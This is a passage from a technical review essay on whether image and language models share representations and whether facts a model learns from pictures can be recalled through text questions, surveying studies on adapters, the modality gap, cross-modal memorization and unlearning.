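Gideoni and colleagues emphasize that the gap between vision and text is about three times the gap within one modality. But their within-modality pairs are different sizes of the same model. On the same measure, DINOv3 is over three times as far from CLIP's image network as from a text model, though DINOv3 and CLIP's image network both process pictures. This is probably because models differ in their usual range of cosine similarities. If one model's values run from 0.6 to 0.9 and another's from 0 to 1, the gap will be large even when both models rank every pair of inputs identically. The gaps rule out an exact rotation, but they are poor evidence that the difference comes from the modality.

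### Zebras that a VLM cannot name

Gideoni and colleagues make a better case with their VLM experiments. They trained adapters, the small networks that connect a VLM's image model to its language model, on pictures paired with text, after removing certain concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas, from the data. The image model could already classify zebras, and the language model could say what a zebra is. If the two representations matched well, an adapter trained without zebras should still map the image model's representation of a zebra to the language model's.

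Adapters mostly did not generalize to concepts missing from their training data. In a small captioning system, the language model named the missing concepts in 1.2 percent of their pictures, compared with 84 percent when the adapter was trained on the full data. More complex adapters did little better. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model whose image network was trained only on ImageNet labels, the figures were 21.5 and 87.3 percent.

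It is unclear whether the larger model did better because of its scale or because of leaked examples. In an early run, about 20 picture-text pairs with the spelling "tooth brush" got past the filter, and the model detected toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved LLaVA's score on the missing concepts.

In two of its failures, LLaVA described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. The adapter had passed on the stripes and the shape but not enough for the language model to name either one correctly.

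This failure fits poorly with the claim that information is missing from the data. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the caption "green" omits the exact shade in a picture, which no adapter can restore. But both models can identify the zebra separately, so nothing comparable is missing there. The failure could occur because the models organize information differently, or because the paired training covered too few concepts to determine a general map.

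They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image models. Versions whose image model had a higher mutual kNN with the language model tended to do better on four benchmarks of tasks that vision-language models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two benchmarks that mainly test reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. But 26 of the 37 image models had further training, some of it for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks or sorting chest X-rays. That training could have lowered both alignment and general visual skill.

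Gideoni and colleagues call most of this evidence circumstantial, and they have not shown that better alignment repairs the failures. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* follows the same line of argument and adds that letting the models reason or giving them examples in the prompt doesn't help.

### Do the two results conflict?

Like Gideoni and colleagues, Murphy and Brostow show that two models differ by a rotation exactly when their inner products match, up to a common scale. They then measure the match on held-out words. The correlation between two models' similarities was about 0.76 between language models and 0.33 between language models and Qwen3-VL. An exact rotation would require a correlation of 1, so these results support Gideoni and colleagues' conclusion that no exact rotation exists.

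The two studies also map different kinds of vectors. Murphy and Brostow's vectors describe how to make a model output a given word or class, while Gideoni and colleagues use the vectors a model produces when it receives a picture or a text. The two kinds can behave differently in the same model, as DINOv2 and DINOv3 show.

The two studies overlap most on image models trained with ImageNet labels, where both find partial agreement between the models' representations. A rotation moves a classifier toward the right family of objects, and an adapter turns a zebra into a striped giraffe. Murphy and Brostow call this approximate convergence and Gideoni and colleagues call it misalignment, but the findings are compatible.

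The two groups disagree mainly about scale. Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist in larger models, but they infer this from the nature of the data, and in their own results the vision models' analogy scores rise weakly with size. Murphy and Brostow offer little evidence against this prediction. Among language models, agreement between J-spaces stopped rising at about a billion parameters when measured by CKA, but kept rising when measured by mutual kNN. Neither group repeated its main image-text experiment across a wide range of model sizes.

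### Working alike and being organized alike

LLaVA works well after full training, even though its vision encoder and language model represent information differently enough that it struggles with concepts missing from its adapter's training data. Successfully connecting two models is therefore weak evidence that they organize information in the same way. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) makes this point about model stitching.

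A linear layer can join two models even if they arrange the same pictures differently. Suppose an image classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, and another model puts the pictures of each class into a tight, separate cluster. A linear layer can usually map the ten clusters to where the classifier represents its ten classes. The joined network will then work, even if the second model places zebras beside buses and horses beside boats.

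*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that stitching is too lenient when the joining layer is trained only to produce the right output, because that layer can exploit irregularities in how the models make decisions. Matching the two models' vectors directly at the join is too strict because it penalizes differences that don't affect later layers. The paper proposes training the joining layer to reproduce the receiving model's internal processing from the join up to its second-to-last layer.

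In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance implies well-organized representations, even within a single network. They question the belief that representations improve with scale, and cite Huh and colleagues as one source of that belief. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which a network handles one piece of knowledge in several disconnected ways, and "entangled" ones, in which behaviors that should be independent interfere with each other.

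If they are right, a network might represent zebras in savanna photographs differently from zebras in cartoons, and a map fitted on the photographs could fail on the cartoons. The Jacobian lens would tend to hide this difference because it averages over many texts or images. Murphy and Brostow found that averages over two halves of their texts were almost identical, but a stable average can still combine directions that vary considerably between texts.

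## What alignment implies about reaching facts through text

Researchers fit the maps between models, but a model has to connect pictures to words on its own to answer a question in words about something it has learned only from pictures.

Suppose a model trains on photographs of a fictional lighthouse at Sorrel Point. The photographs show a red door, which no text in the training data mentions. Someone then asks, in words alone, what color the lighthouse's door is. For the model to answer correctly, five things have to happen:

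1. Training on the photographs teaches the model that this lighthouse has a red door.
2. The model's weights store the connection.
3. The words "Sorrel Point lighthouse" produce roughly the same internal state as a photograph of it.
4. Later layers retrieve the red door from that state.
5. The model puts the answer into words.

The evidence for convergence bears only on the third step. Mutual kNN and the other scores don't measure what a model learns from a particular photograph, where it stores that information or whether it can describe it. The third step still matters for text access (using a question in words alone to retrieve a fact the model holds). If the name and the photograph produced exactly the same state, the fourth step would follow, because later layers can't treat identical states differently.

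But the model also has to connect the name to this particular lighthouse. A caption could make that connection. Without one, the model would have to infer it from how the lighthouse relates to everything else, which requires the relationships among pictures to match those among texts in fine detail. In the largest gallery that Koepke and colleagues tested, only about one item in a thousand had the same nearest neighbor in an image model and a language model.

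### Should images improve language models?

Huh and colleagues reason that if images and text lead to the same representation, either kind of data should help a model find it. So a developer who wants the best language model should also train it on images. In theory, they write, there should be a conversion rate between pixels and words as training data. They also expect language models to have some grounding in the visual world without any paired data. Pairs might then mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

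*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does not predict that a model will handle a new kind of input immediately. It discusses William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind, on gaining sight, could tell shapes apart by sight alone. Its answer is that the person could not at first, but after some visual experience could easily match the shapes to those already known by touch.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that images help with text. The report lists 34 exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. The version with vision scored higher on 7, lower on 2 and the same on 25. It gained six points on the quantitative part of the GRE but lost six on one of two high-school mathematics contests. This is weak support for the claim, because the exams included images where a question needed them, so some of the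 gain may come from reading the figures. The table also labels the other version only "no vision", which could mean a model trained without images or the same model tested without them.

Later studies made this comparison by training models from scratch. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video slightly improved the prediction of web text, while adding captioned pictures slightly worsened it. On a second, less familiar collection of texts, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. They suspect that the loss comes from the captions' wording, which differs from ordinary text, rather than from the images.

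Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, kept the training text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of captioned pictures and illustrated documents. Average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same, but the models trained with images did better on text-only spatial reasoning questions. Of these results, this is the most encouraging for reaching through text what a model learned from images, although it concerns a general skill and not a particular fact.

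Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much text the multimodal data can replace. When they added 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, the model needed about 10 percent less computing power on text to predict it equally well. At that ratio, each multimodal token replaced a little over a third of a text token. At the smallest ratio they tried, 10 to 100, it replaced about half. But the multimodal data contained text too, so the rate for images alone could be much lower. Adding the multimodal data also increased the total computing power used, by about 17 percent at the highest ratio.

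Images seem to help less when training data are scarce. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), multimodal models led text-only ones early in training but ended below them on a grammar test. The images may not be the cause, because a model trained only on the text from the multimodal runs also scored lower than one trained on the original text (70.6 against 75.2). *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites multiple studies reporting that adding images to an already trained language model tends to lower its performance on text-only tasks.

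All these tests average over many questions, most of which a model can learn to answer from text. A small gain on them, or none, therefore doesn't show whether a model can answer a question about the red door.

### A shared space inside one model

More relevant evidence comes from the internal states of single models that handle several kinds of input. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that such a model gives inputs with similar meanings similar internal states, whatever their language or modality. They borrow the term "semantic hub" from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region integrates information from the different senses.

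In the middle layers of several language models, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar states than unrelated sentences did. The logit lens applies a model's final readout to earlier layers to find which word a state is closest to. By this measure, when Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its states in many of the later layers were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. Adding the difference between the states for "Good" and "Bad" also changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text in the intended direction.

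In a comparison of 1,000 photographs with their captions, two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, represented a photograph more similarly to its own caption than to other captions, although neither model's training directly rewarded this. When LLaVA was given a plain red, green, blue or black image, the name of the color was the word in its vocabulary closest to the model's internal state for up to about 20 percent of image patches in the middle layers.

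They then tested whether Chameleon uses this shared space. They gave it images with two colors and overwrote the model's states for one color with a vector computed from the words for that color and a third color. When asked which colors the image contained, the model could be steered to name the third color instead of the overwritten one. Because they changed only one of the two colors, a general bias toward the new word would have counted as a failure.

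So a word can replace part of a picture inside one model, which is close to what the third and fourth steps require. But the model had learned these colors from both pictures and text. Wu and colleagues did not teach it something new through one modality and then test it through the other. Being more similar to the right caption than to a random one is also a much weaker condition than producing the same state.

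### The same arrangement in a different place

The scores used to measure convergence ignore rotation, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a picture and the word for what it shows have similar vectors. For example, a single model could use model A's dog and cat vectors from the earlier toy example for pictures, and model B's, which are A's turned by ninety degrees, for words.

Suppose the model learns from pictures that dogs have some property, and a later layer detects that property by checking whether the inner product with (1, −1) exceeds 0.5.

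| Input | Vector | Inner product with (1, −1) | Property detected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| picture of a dog | (1, 0) | 1.0 | yes |
| picture of a cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | no |
| the word "dog" | (0, 1) | −1.0 | no |
| the word "cat" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 | no |

The model has stored the fact and arranges pictures and words in exactly the same way, yet the word "dog" doesn't retrieve the fact. A fitted rotation would fix this, but the model would have to learn that rotation itself.

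Something similar happens in CLIP, even though its training brings each picture close to its own caption. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's picture and caption vectors occupy two completely separate regions, which they call the modality gap. The centers of the two regions are 0.82 apart, while the maximum possible distance between any two vectors is 2, because they all have length one.

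They trace the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors to the networks' state before training. A deep network tends to put all its outputs in a narrow cone, so any two inputs get fairly similar vectors. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different inputs was 0.99. CLIP's image and text networks start from different random weights, which produce different cones. The gap appears even when both networks process the same data, so it doesn't require a difference between pictures and words.

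Training then keeps the two regions apart. CLIP scores picture $i$ against caption $j$ by the inner product $x_i \cdot y_j$, and its objective depends only on how the scores compare with one another. If we add the same vector $c$ to every caption, the score becomes

$$x_i \cdot (y_j + c) = x_i \cdot y_j + x_i \cdot c$$

When $c$ is perpendicular to the differences between pictures, $x_i \cdot c$ is the same for all of them. Every score then changes by the same amount, and the objective doesn't change at all. (CLIP rescales its vectors to length one, so this simple argument applies to it only approximately.)

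Later work disagrees about how much of the gap comes from the starting weights. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated training without the factors that earlier studies had blamed, found that a gap still remained, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that models trained this way often still have a pronounced gap.

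The gap between CLIP's picture vectors and caption vectors doesn't stop it from matching pictures to captions, since the right caption only has to be closer to the picture than the other captions are. But a later layer that learned to detect a fact from picture vectors alone might fail to detect it from caption vectors, because they lie elsewhere. Still, a constant offset is easy to remove, so a network trained on both kinds of input might learn to correct for it.

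### Separate models and single models

Most of the evidence for convergence compares an image model with a separately trained language model, but whether facts can be reached through text is a question about a single model. The semantic hub results suggest that training one model on both modalities could create shared states that two separate models would lack.

A single model can also process images and text partly separately. In the default design that Tong and colleagues used, image and text tokens share the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the input, but go through separate feed-forward networks, which process each position on its own. This design predicted text better than one with shared feed-forward networks. It might also make facts learned from images harder to reach through text, because language models seem to rely on their feed-forward networks to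 recall facts. If the image tokens' network stored the fact about the red door, the words of a question would never pass through that network.

### One fact among 1,024 items

The convergence scores are also averages over many items, so a single fact has almost no effect on them. Suppose a model learns something about one item in the gallery and gives that item a completely new vector. With $n$ items and $k$ neighbors per item, mutual kNN can change in two ways.

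The item's own neighbor list may change entirely, which shifts its share of common neighbors by at most 1. The item may also enter or leave other items' lists. There are $n$ lists with $k$ places each, so a typical item appears in about $k$ of them. When it moves, it drops out of about $k$ lists and enters about $k$ others. Each of those $2k$ lists changes by one neighbor, which shifts its share by at most $1/k$. The largest change in the average is therefore about

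$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + 2k\cdot\frac{1}{k}\right) = \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{1024} \approx 0.003$$

This doesn't depend on $k$. An unusual item that appears in many lists could have a larger effect. The highest score that Huh and colleagues discuss is 0.16, so the change would be at most about 2 percent of it. The change is also no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of items, since a score of 0.14 on 1,024 items has a sampling error of about 0.003 even if we treat every neighbor as an independent draw. RSA is no more sensitive, because one item appears in only 0.2 percent of the pairs.

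Learning the color of a door would hardly move the lighthouse's vector, so the real effect would be far smaller than this limit. The model might also store the fact in its weights without moving the vector at all. A rising alignment score therefore can't show whether a model has learned a particular fact or whether a question in words can retrieve it.

### Facts from text, questions about pictures

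A more direct approach is to test whether a model can use facts learned in one modality when questioned in another. Most studies of this kind take facts a model learned from text and test them with a picture, which is the opposite direction from the red door.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, asked seven vision-language models two versions of each question. One version named the subject, such as Stonehenge, and included an uninformative image, such as random pixels. The other included a photograph of the subject and referred to it without naming it. They kept a question only if the model could identify the subject from the photograph and answer correctly when given both the photograph and the name. They also removed questions the model could answer by guessing.

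The models answered 84.7 percent of questions correctly when the text named the subject and 42.1 percent when only a picture identified it. The filter probably exaggerates the difference, because it kept questions the model had already answered correctly with the name and did not require the same for the picture alone. Even so, the models failed on many questions although they could recognize the subject and had the relevant knowledge.

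The problem extends beyond stored facts to arithmetic. In one test, the models had to add a number to a digit. They got 98.7 percent right when the digit was in the text and 31.3 percent when it was in an image, although they could identify the digit in the image when asked.

### Recognized too late for recall

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models recall facts, seeking to explain why a model can recognize Stonehenge but fail to use what it has learned about it. Earlier research found that feed-forward networks in early layers take in the representation of a name and add information about the thing it names. Later layers then use that information at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

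Venhoff and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the representation of the subject and estimating how much each part of the network contributed to the change in the answer. In all the language models they examined, the parts that mattered were the early layers at the position of the name and the middle to late layers at the last position of the question.

When the subject appears only in a picture, the model must first identify it. In three LLaVA-type models, the early site was inactive. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's states could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or late layers onward, after the layers that look up facts. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, classifiers could identify the object at every layer, and both sites were active for pictures as well as names.

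They then compared 14 vision-language models with their language models on 1,000 questions each, counting only questions whose subject the vision-language model had identified. The table shows some of the results, including a second test in which the models reasoned in words before answering.

| Vision-language model | Subject named | Subject pictured | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, with reasoning |
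| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures, but for four of those eleven the difference was 4 points or less, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 questions. The large drops were mostly in models that connect an existing language model to an image network with relatively little further training. Extensive training on images and text together, or training on both from the start, seems to reduce the drop.

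Some of LLaVA's loss in this comparison could come from forgetting facts rather than failing to reach them from a picture, because its developers trained the language model further when they connected it to images. Ashok and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the same model both versions of a question, and they also found a large gap for LLaVA.

The reasoning results support the late-recognition explanation. A model that first writes the subject's name can then look up facts from that name as it would with any other text. With reasoning, both Pixtral models closed the gap and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of it, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve.

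Venhoff and colleagues also took the early feed-forward outputs that the original language model computed from the name and copied them into the LLaVA models as they processed the picture. This recovered 35 percent of the lost accuracy, compared with 16 percent when they copied the outputs into random positions. The method chose the position that most favored the language model's answer, so the difference may overstate how much the missing outputs explain.

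These results don't settle what would happen with the red door. A question about the door starts with the lighthouse's name, so the model doesn't have to recognize a picture. The difficulty could instead come from where training stored the fact. If a model recognizes a pictured lighthouse only in its middle layers, it might attach the red door to states at that depth. The early layers, which look up facts about a name, would then contain nothing about the door. The next section covers experiments that can test this by teaching a fact through images and asking about it in words.

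### Borrowing categories from a language model

Knowledge of categories transfers from text to images more easily than knowledge of particular things. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, to small Qwen3 language models. They trained only the adapter between the models, called the projector.

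The projector learned from yes-or-no questions about specific objects, such as whether an image contained a koala. In the strictest version, no training question used a broader category such as "animal" or "bird". After training, the system still identified the 53 broader categories in new photographs with accuracy well above chance. With random weights in place of the language model's pretrained ones, accuracy was close to chance. The knowledge that a koala is an animal must therefore have come from the language model's training on text.

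Here the projector had trained on pictures of every object, and only the word for the broader category was missing. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Gideoni and colleagues that adapters mostly fail on concepts missing from their training data.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the language model applies a rule such as "if crow, then bird". They retrained the projector with mismatched labels, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. If the model applied the rule regardless of what the pictures looked like, it should have classified a kayak picture as containing a bird. Instead, its performance on the broader categories fell to about chance. When they shuffled labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles, performance was almost the same as with correct labels.

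The system therefore needs the members of a category to look alike. It also identified categories more easily when the pictures within them had more similar DINOv2 vectors, whereas how much the language model had learned about a category from text made no detectable difference. Convergence should help in cases like this, because the image model and the language model both group birds together. It is much less clear that a model could learn a fact this way about one particular bird or lighthouse that looks much like many others.

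## Experiments that teach facts through images and ask in words

Training a model on a few photographs of one lighthouse would hardly change any alignment score, so researchers have to question the model to find out whether it can put a fact from those photographs into words. They usually take a model that already handles images and text, fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) on invented facts in one modality, and then ask about those facts in the other.

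In some of these experiments, the picture is only a cue and the answer comes as text, for example when a model learns which name goes with which face. Transfer to words is much weaker in the others, where the picture itself contains the answer, as with the red door at Sorrel Point.

### A hundred invented people

Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people. Each had a name, a three-digit "favorite number" and a set of visible traits, such as hairstyle, clothing and background. For each person, an image generator made 101 pictures and a language model wrote 101 descriptions in the tone of someone describing a friend. The researchers kept one picture and one description of each person for testing.

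They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. One copy learned to name people from pictures, and another learned to name them from descriptions. The table shows how often each copy gave the right name for the test items. The ranges cover three runs, in which the models also learned the favorite numbers in different ways.

| Trained on | Asked with a picture | Asked with a description |
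| --- | --- | --- |
| pictures | 100% | 62–68% |
| descriptions | 35–36% | 100% |

A random guess among 100 names would be right 1 percent of the time. But the names fit each person's background and gender, which had only 16 combinations, so a model that recognized only those two traits and picked a fitting name would be right about 16 percent of the time. Both models did better, so they had connected finer details across modalities. The gap is still large, and transfer from pictures to words worked better than the reverse.

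When the model trained on the same picture of each person in every round, its accuracy began to fall after 25 rounds. Using a new picture each round prevented this and brought accuracy close to perfect in the trained modality. It did not raise the transfer rate, which is the gain in accuracy in the other modality for each point gained in the trained one. Telling the model in the prompt to recall what it had learned "from another domain" made no significant difference either.

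The rate can still rise, though. With varied inputs, accuracy in the other modality kept improving after accuracy in the trained one had plateaued, most clearly in transfer from pictures to descriptions. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap, and testing only the trained modality would not show the change.

### Does a larger model carry more across?

Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Larger models were more accurate in both modalities, but the transfer rate stayed nearly the same.

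Suppose a small model learns 60 of the 100 people from pictures and can name 36 of them from descriptions, while a large model learns 90 and can name 54 (these numbers are invented). The large model answers more questions in words only because it learned more from the pictures. Both models can name, from descriptions, 60 percent of the people they learned.

Huh and colleagues expect larger models to represent images and text more alike. If that similarity is what lets a model answer questions in words about facts it learned from images, the share of facts that carries over should grow with model size. Wen and colleagues found no such growth across a nearly sevenfold range of sizes, but they tested only three sizes of one model family, Gemma 3, and didn't measure alignment in those models. The larger versions may represent images and text no more alike than the smallest does, in which case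 there was no reason to expect better transfer.

Extra training on captioned pictures raised the transfer rate, but only when the pictures showed similar invented people. Captioned pictures of everyday scenes from COCO didn't help. So transfer seems to depend on whether the model has already linked pictures and words within the same subject. If this also holds in ordinary training, a developer who filters a subject out of captions as well as running text would remove the examples that help a model express in words what it learned from pictures.

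### Asking by name

A question about the lighthouse would identify it by name, which doesn't indicate what it looks like. Wen and colleagues tested this case in some of their runs. One model learned both the names and the favorite numbers from pictures, and another learned both from descriptions. The table shows how often each gave the right favorite number.

| Cue in the question | Taught with pictures | Taught with descriptions |
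| --- | --- | --- |
| a picture | 100% | 31% |
| a description | 50% | 100% |
| the name | 7% | 8% |

The model almost always failed when asked by name, and it failed just as often when it had learned everything in words, so the pictures can't be the cause. During training, the name was always the answer, and earlier research had found that language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The order of name and picture in the training data may therefore matter as much as the modality.

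In these runs, the favorite number was still given as text. In another test, Wen and colleagues printed it on the training pictures and trained the model only to name the people, so the number was visible but irrelevant to the task. They checked whether the model made smaller errors on pictures with the correct number than on pictures with someone else's. A score of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. The score rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7 over 100 rounds of training, so the model had stored some trace of the numbers. But when they tried to extract the numbers directly, they almost never succeeded.

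### Practice on picture questions

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite asymmetry in *BLEnD-Vis*, which uses multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. A text question names something, such as a dish, and asks which of four places it goes with. The picture version shows a generated image and replaces the name with a phrase such as "this food". They fine-tuned four models on one version and tested them on the other. The table gives each model's accuracy before fine-tuning and its gain in percentage points.

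| Model | Text questions, after training on picture questions | Picture questions, after training on text questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 44.22 (+8.60) | 63.63 (+14.72) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.83 (+3.83) | 85.25 (+5.81) |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 51.39 (+2.33) | 52.67 (+39.93) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 51.73 (+1.18) | 80.64 (+4.14) |

Models gained an average of 3.98 points on text questions after learning from pictures, and 16.15 points on picture questions after learning from text. Without PaliGemma2 the second figure falls to about 8, but all four models gained more in that direction. Text questions had more room for improvement, so a ceiling effect can't explain the smaller gains on them.

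However, these numbers don't measure recall of taught facts. To prevent leaks, Tan and colleagues split the data by question template, so the models never trained on the facts in the test. They could carry over only practice at this type of question. PaliGemma2's 40-point gain on untaught facts suggests that it mainly learned how to answer in this format.

The pictures may also contain hints. Before any fine-tuning, the twelve models that Tan and colleagues tested averaged 70 percent accuracy on picture questions and 52 percent on the matching text questions. The image generator's prompt named the region, so a picture of a dish might also show a regional table setting. A model trained on such pictures can learn to use the setting, which doesn't help it answer a text question.

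### Facts that appear only in the picture

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the red door in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*. They took unified models, which can generate both images and text, and taught them facts by training them to generate images. A training example might pair the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" with a picture of a jersey bearing the number 10. Neither the prompts nor the invented names revealed the answer. The researchers then asked, in text alone, what number is on Arvenbrock's jersey. Training and the question both started with the name, unlike in the persona runs.

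There were 50 invented items in each of seven categories: the color of a font, the number of objects in a collection, the shape of a badge, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, the larger of two countries on a map, the number on a jersey and the title of a book. Each item had about 25 pictures. The models also trained on 10,000 unrelated text questions to learn the answer format.

After this training, Li and colleagues had each model draw the item, and a vision-language model judged whether the drawing showed the right fact. They also asked each model the question in text. The first two rows of the table give the results, and the other rows give the results after the extra training described below.

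| | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact correct in a drawing | 31% | 54% | 61% |
| Fact correct in text | 9% | 15% | 20% |
| In text, after practice on text questions | 15% | 13% | 28% |
| In text, after practice that mixes drawing and answering | 17% | 27% | 29% |
| Same, but the model draws before it answers | 21% | 41% | 35% |

Guessing would score 16 percent on average, and only SenseNova-U1 beat that without extra training. Most of its advantage came from the map questions, where it got 34 of 50 right, compared with the 25 expected from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 0.8 percent of the time. But guessing could succeed in twelve combinations of model and category, so the chance of at least one result this good by luck is about 9 percent. This is weak evidence that drawing alone lets a model use facts to answer text questions.

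Much better evidence shows that models can hold a fact and fail to state it in words. SenseNova-U1 drew the correct number on 88 percent of the jerseys but never gave the right number in text. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Modal Aphasia*, with a similar result. The comparison somewhat favors the drawings, because the drawing prompts came from the training data while the text questions were new to the model.

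Li and colleagues split the items in each category in half. They gave the model extra training on one half, using either text questions and answers or responses in which the model draws the item, looks at its drawing and then answers. They then tested it on the other half, whose facts it had still seen only in pictures.

BAGEL improved only to about the level of guessing, so practice may have taught it only which answers are possible, such as that every badge has one of five shapes. The other two models learned more. After the mixed practice, SenseNova-U1 named the right shape for 21 of 25 badges, when guessing would get about five right. GLM-Omni got 16 badges right and also described 10 of 25 flags correctly, up from none. So a model that has practiced connecting its drawings to words for some items can sometimes do the same for others.

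Even then, no model gave a correct jersey number or book title in text for the untrained half. When the models drew the jersey first and read the number off their own drawing, they got 4, 36 and 20 percent of the numbers right, but they still got no book titles right. The improvement on jersey numbers resembles the earlier finding that models recall more about a pictured subject if they first write down its name.

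Training on the drawings seems necessary. GLM-Omni's average in text fell from 27 to 14 percent when Li and colleagues kept the mixed practice but stopped training the model on the image parts.

### Geometry posed in words

Images might also help a model answer questions in words in a more general way, by teaching it to work out what something would look like. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A Failure of Imagination* with short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time, in shuffled order. The model has to count each shape. This is easy from the finished picture, but from the code alone the model has to work out which lines join up and whether the corners are square.

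They compared two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, with the text-only models that their developers had built them from. On the code, the vision-language models did about as well as their text-only parents, and far worse than they did themselves with the picture. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning didn't change this. (LLaVA got only 6 percent right even with the picture, so the researchers left it out of the rest of the study.)

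Singh and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the number of shapes from the models' internal states as they processed the code. The classifiers worked better on these models than on an untrained network, but no better on the vision-language models than on the language models they were built from. Training on text had already produced some visual structure, which adding vision did not increase.

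By contrast, Wu, Wu and colleagues found that models trained on images from the beginning did better at spatial reasoning in text. Timing may explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral started as language models trained on text and gained vision later.

Singh and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two copies of Qwen2.5-VL, in its 7-billion-parameter version:

1. The first copy, the teacher, processes the picture and doesn't change.
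2. The second copy, the student, receives only the code that draws the picture.
3. At the point where an answer would begin, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's internal state in every layer.

The student never trained on the counting question or its answers, and its training pictures had at most four shapes. But it usually beat both the original vision-language model and the text-only model when given the code, even for programs that drew up to eight shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. Because training and testing used the same type of program, the student may have learned little beyond interpreting such programs. Singh and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept on one synthetic task.

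### Removing a fact through text

If questions in words and questions about pictures used the same stored fact, removing that fact through text, known as unlearning it, would remove it for pictures too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* with 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models recognized both by name and from a picture. They wrote passages of true facts about each subject in two versions, one that named the subject and one that showed a picture and referred to "the person in the picture" or similar.

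They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to make these passages less probable, and asked it about facts such as a singer's place of birth. The table shows accuracy for the method that removed the most, on the facts it should remove and on facts about related subjects that it should keep.

| Unlearned through | Asked with | Facts to remove | Facts to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing (original model) | words | 85.1% | 82.3% |
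| nothing (original model) | a picture | 82.6% | 80.8% |
| text | words | 49.8% | 67.4% |
| text | a picture | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| pictures | words | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| pictures | a picture | 45.2% | 66.1% |

Unlearning through text lowered accuracy on the targeted facts by 35 points when questions were asked in words, but by less than 12 when they were asked with pictures. The drop with pictures probably reflects a general decline on such questions rather than removal of the facts, because accuracy on the facts to keep fell by just as much, from 80.8 to 68.9 percent. Unlearning through pictures transferred better to questions in the other format, lowering accuracy in words by 22 points on the targeted facts and by about 12 on the others.

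Model size made little difference here either. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, unlearning through text removed 27 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's original accuracy when tested in words and 9 percent when tested with pictures. The 32-billion-parameter version lost 24 and 8 percent.

Some models show stronger transfer. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and Wang (2026) also found incomplete and asymmetric transfer across three other vision-language architectures, but unlearning through text sometimes carried over strongly to pictures.

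One factor may be how a model first learned the fact. Nobody knows this for the real subjects, but Wen and colleagues controlled it for their invented people. They retrained the models to give each person a different name. When they retrained a model in the modality it had originally learned from, the old name faded about equally for pictures and descriptions. When a model had learned from pictures and they retrained it with descriptions, it lost the old name mainly for descriptions and largely kept it for pictures.

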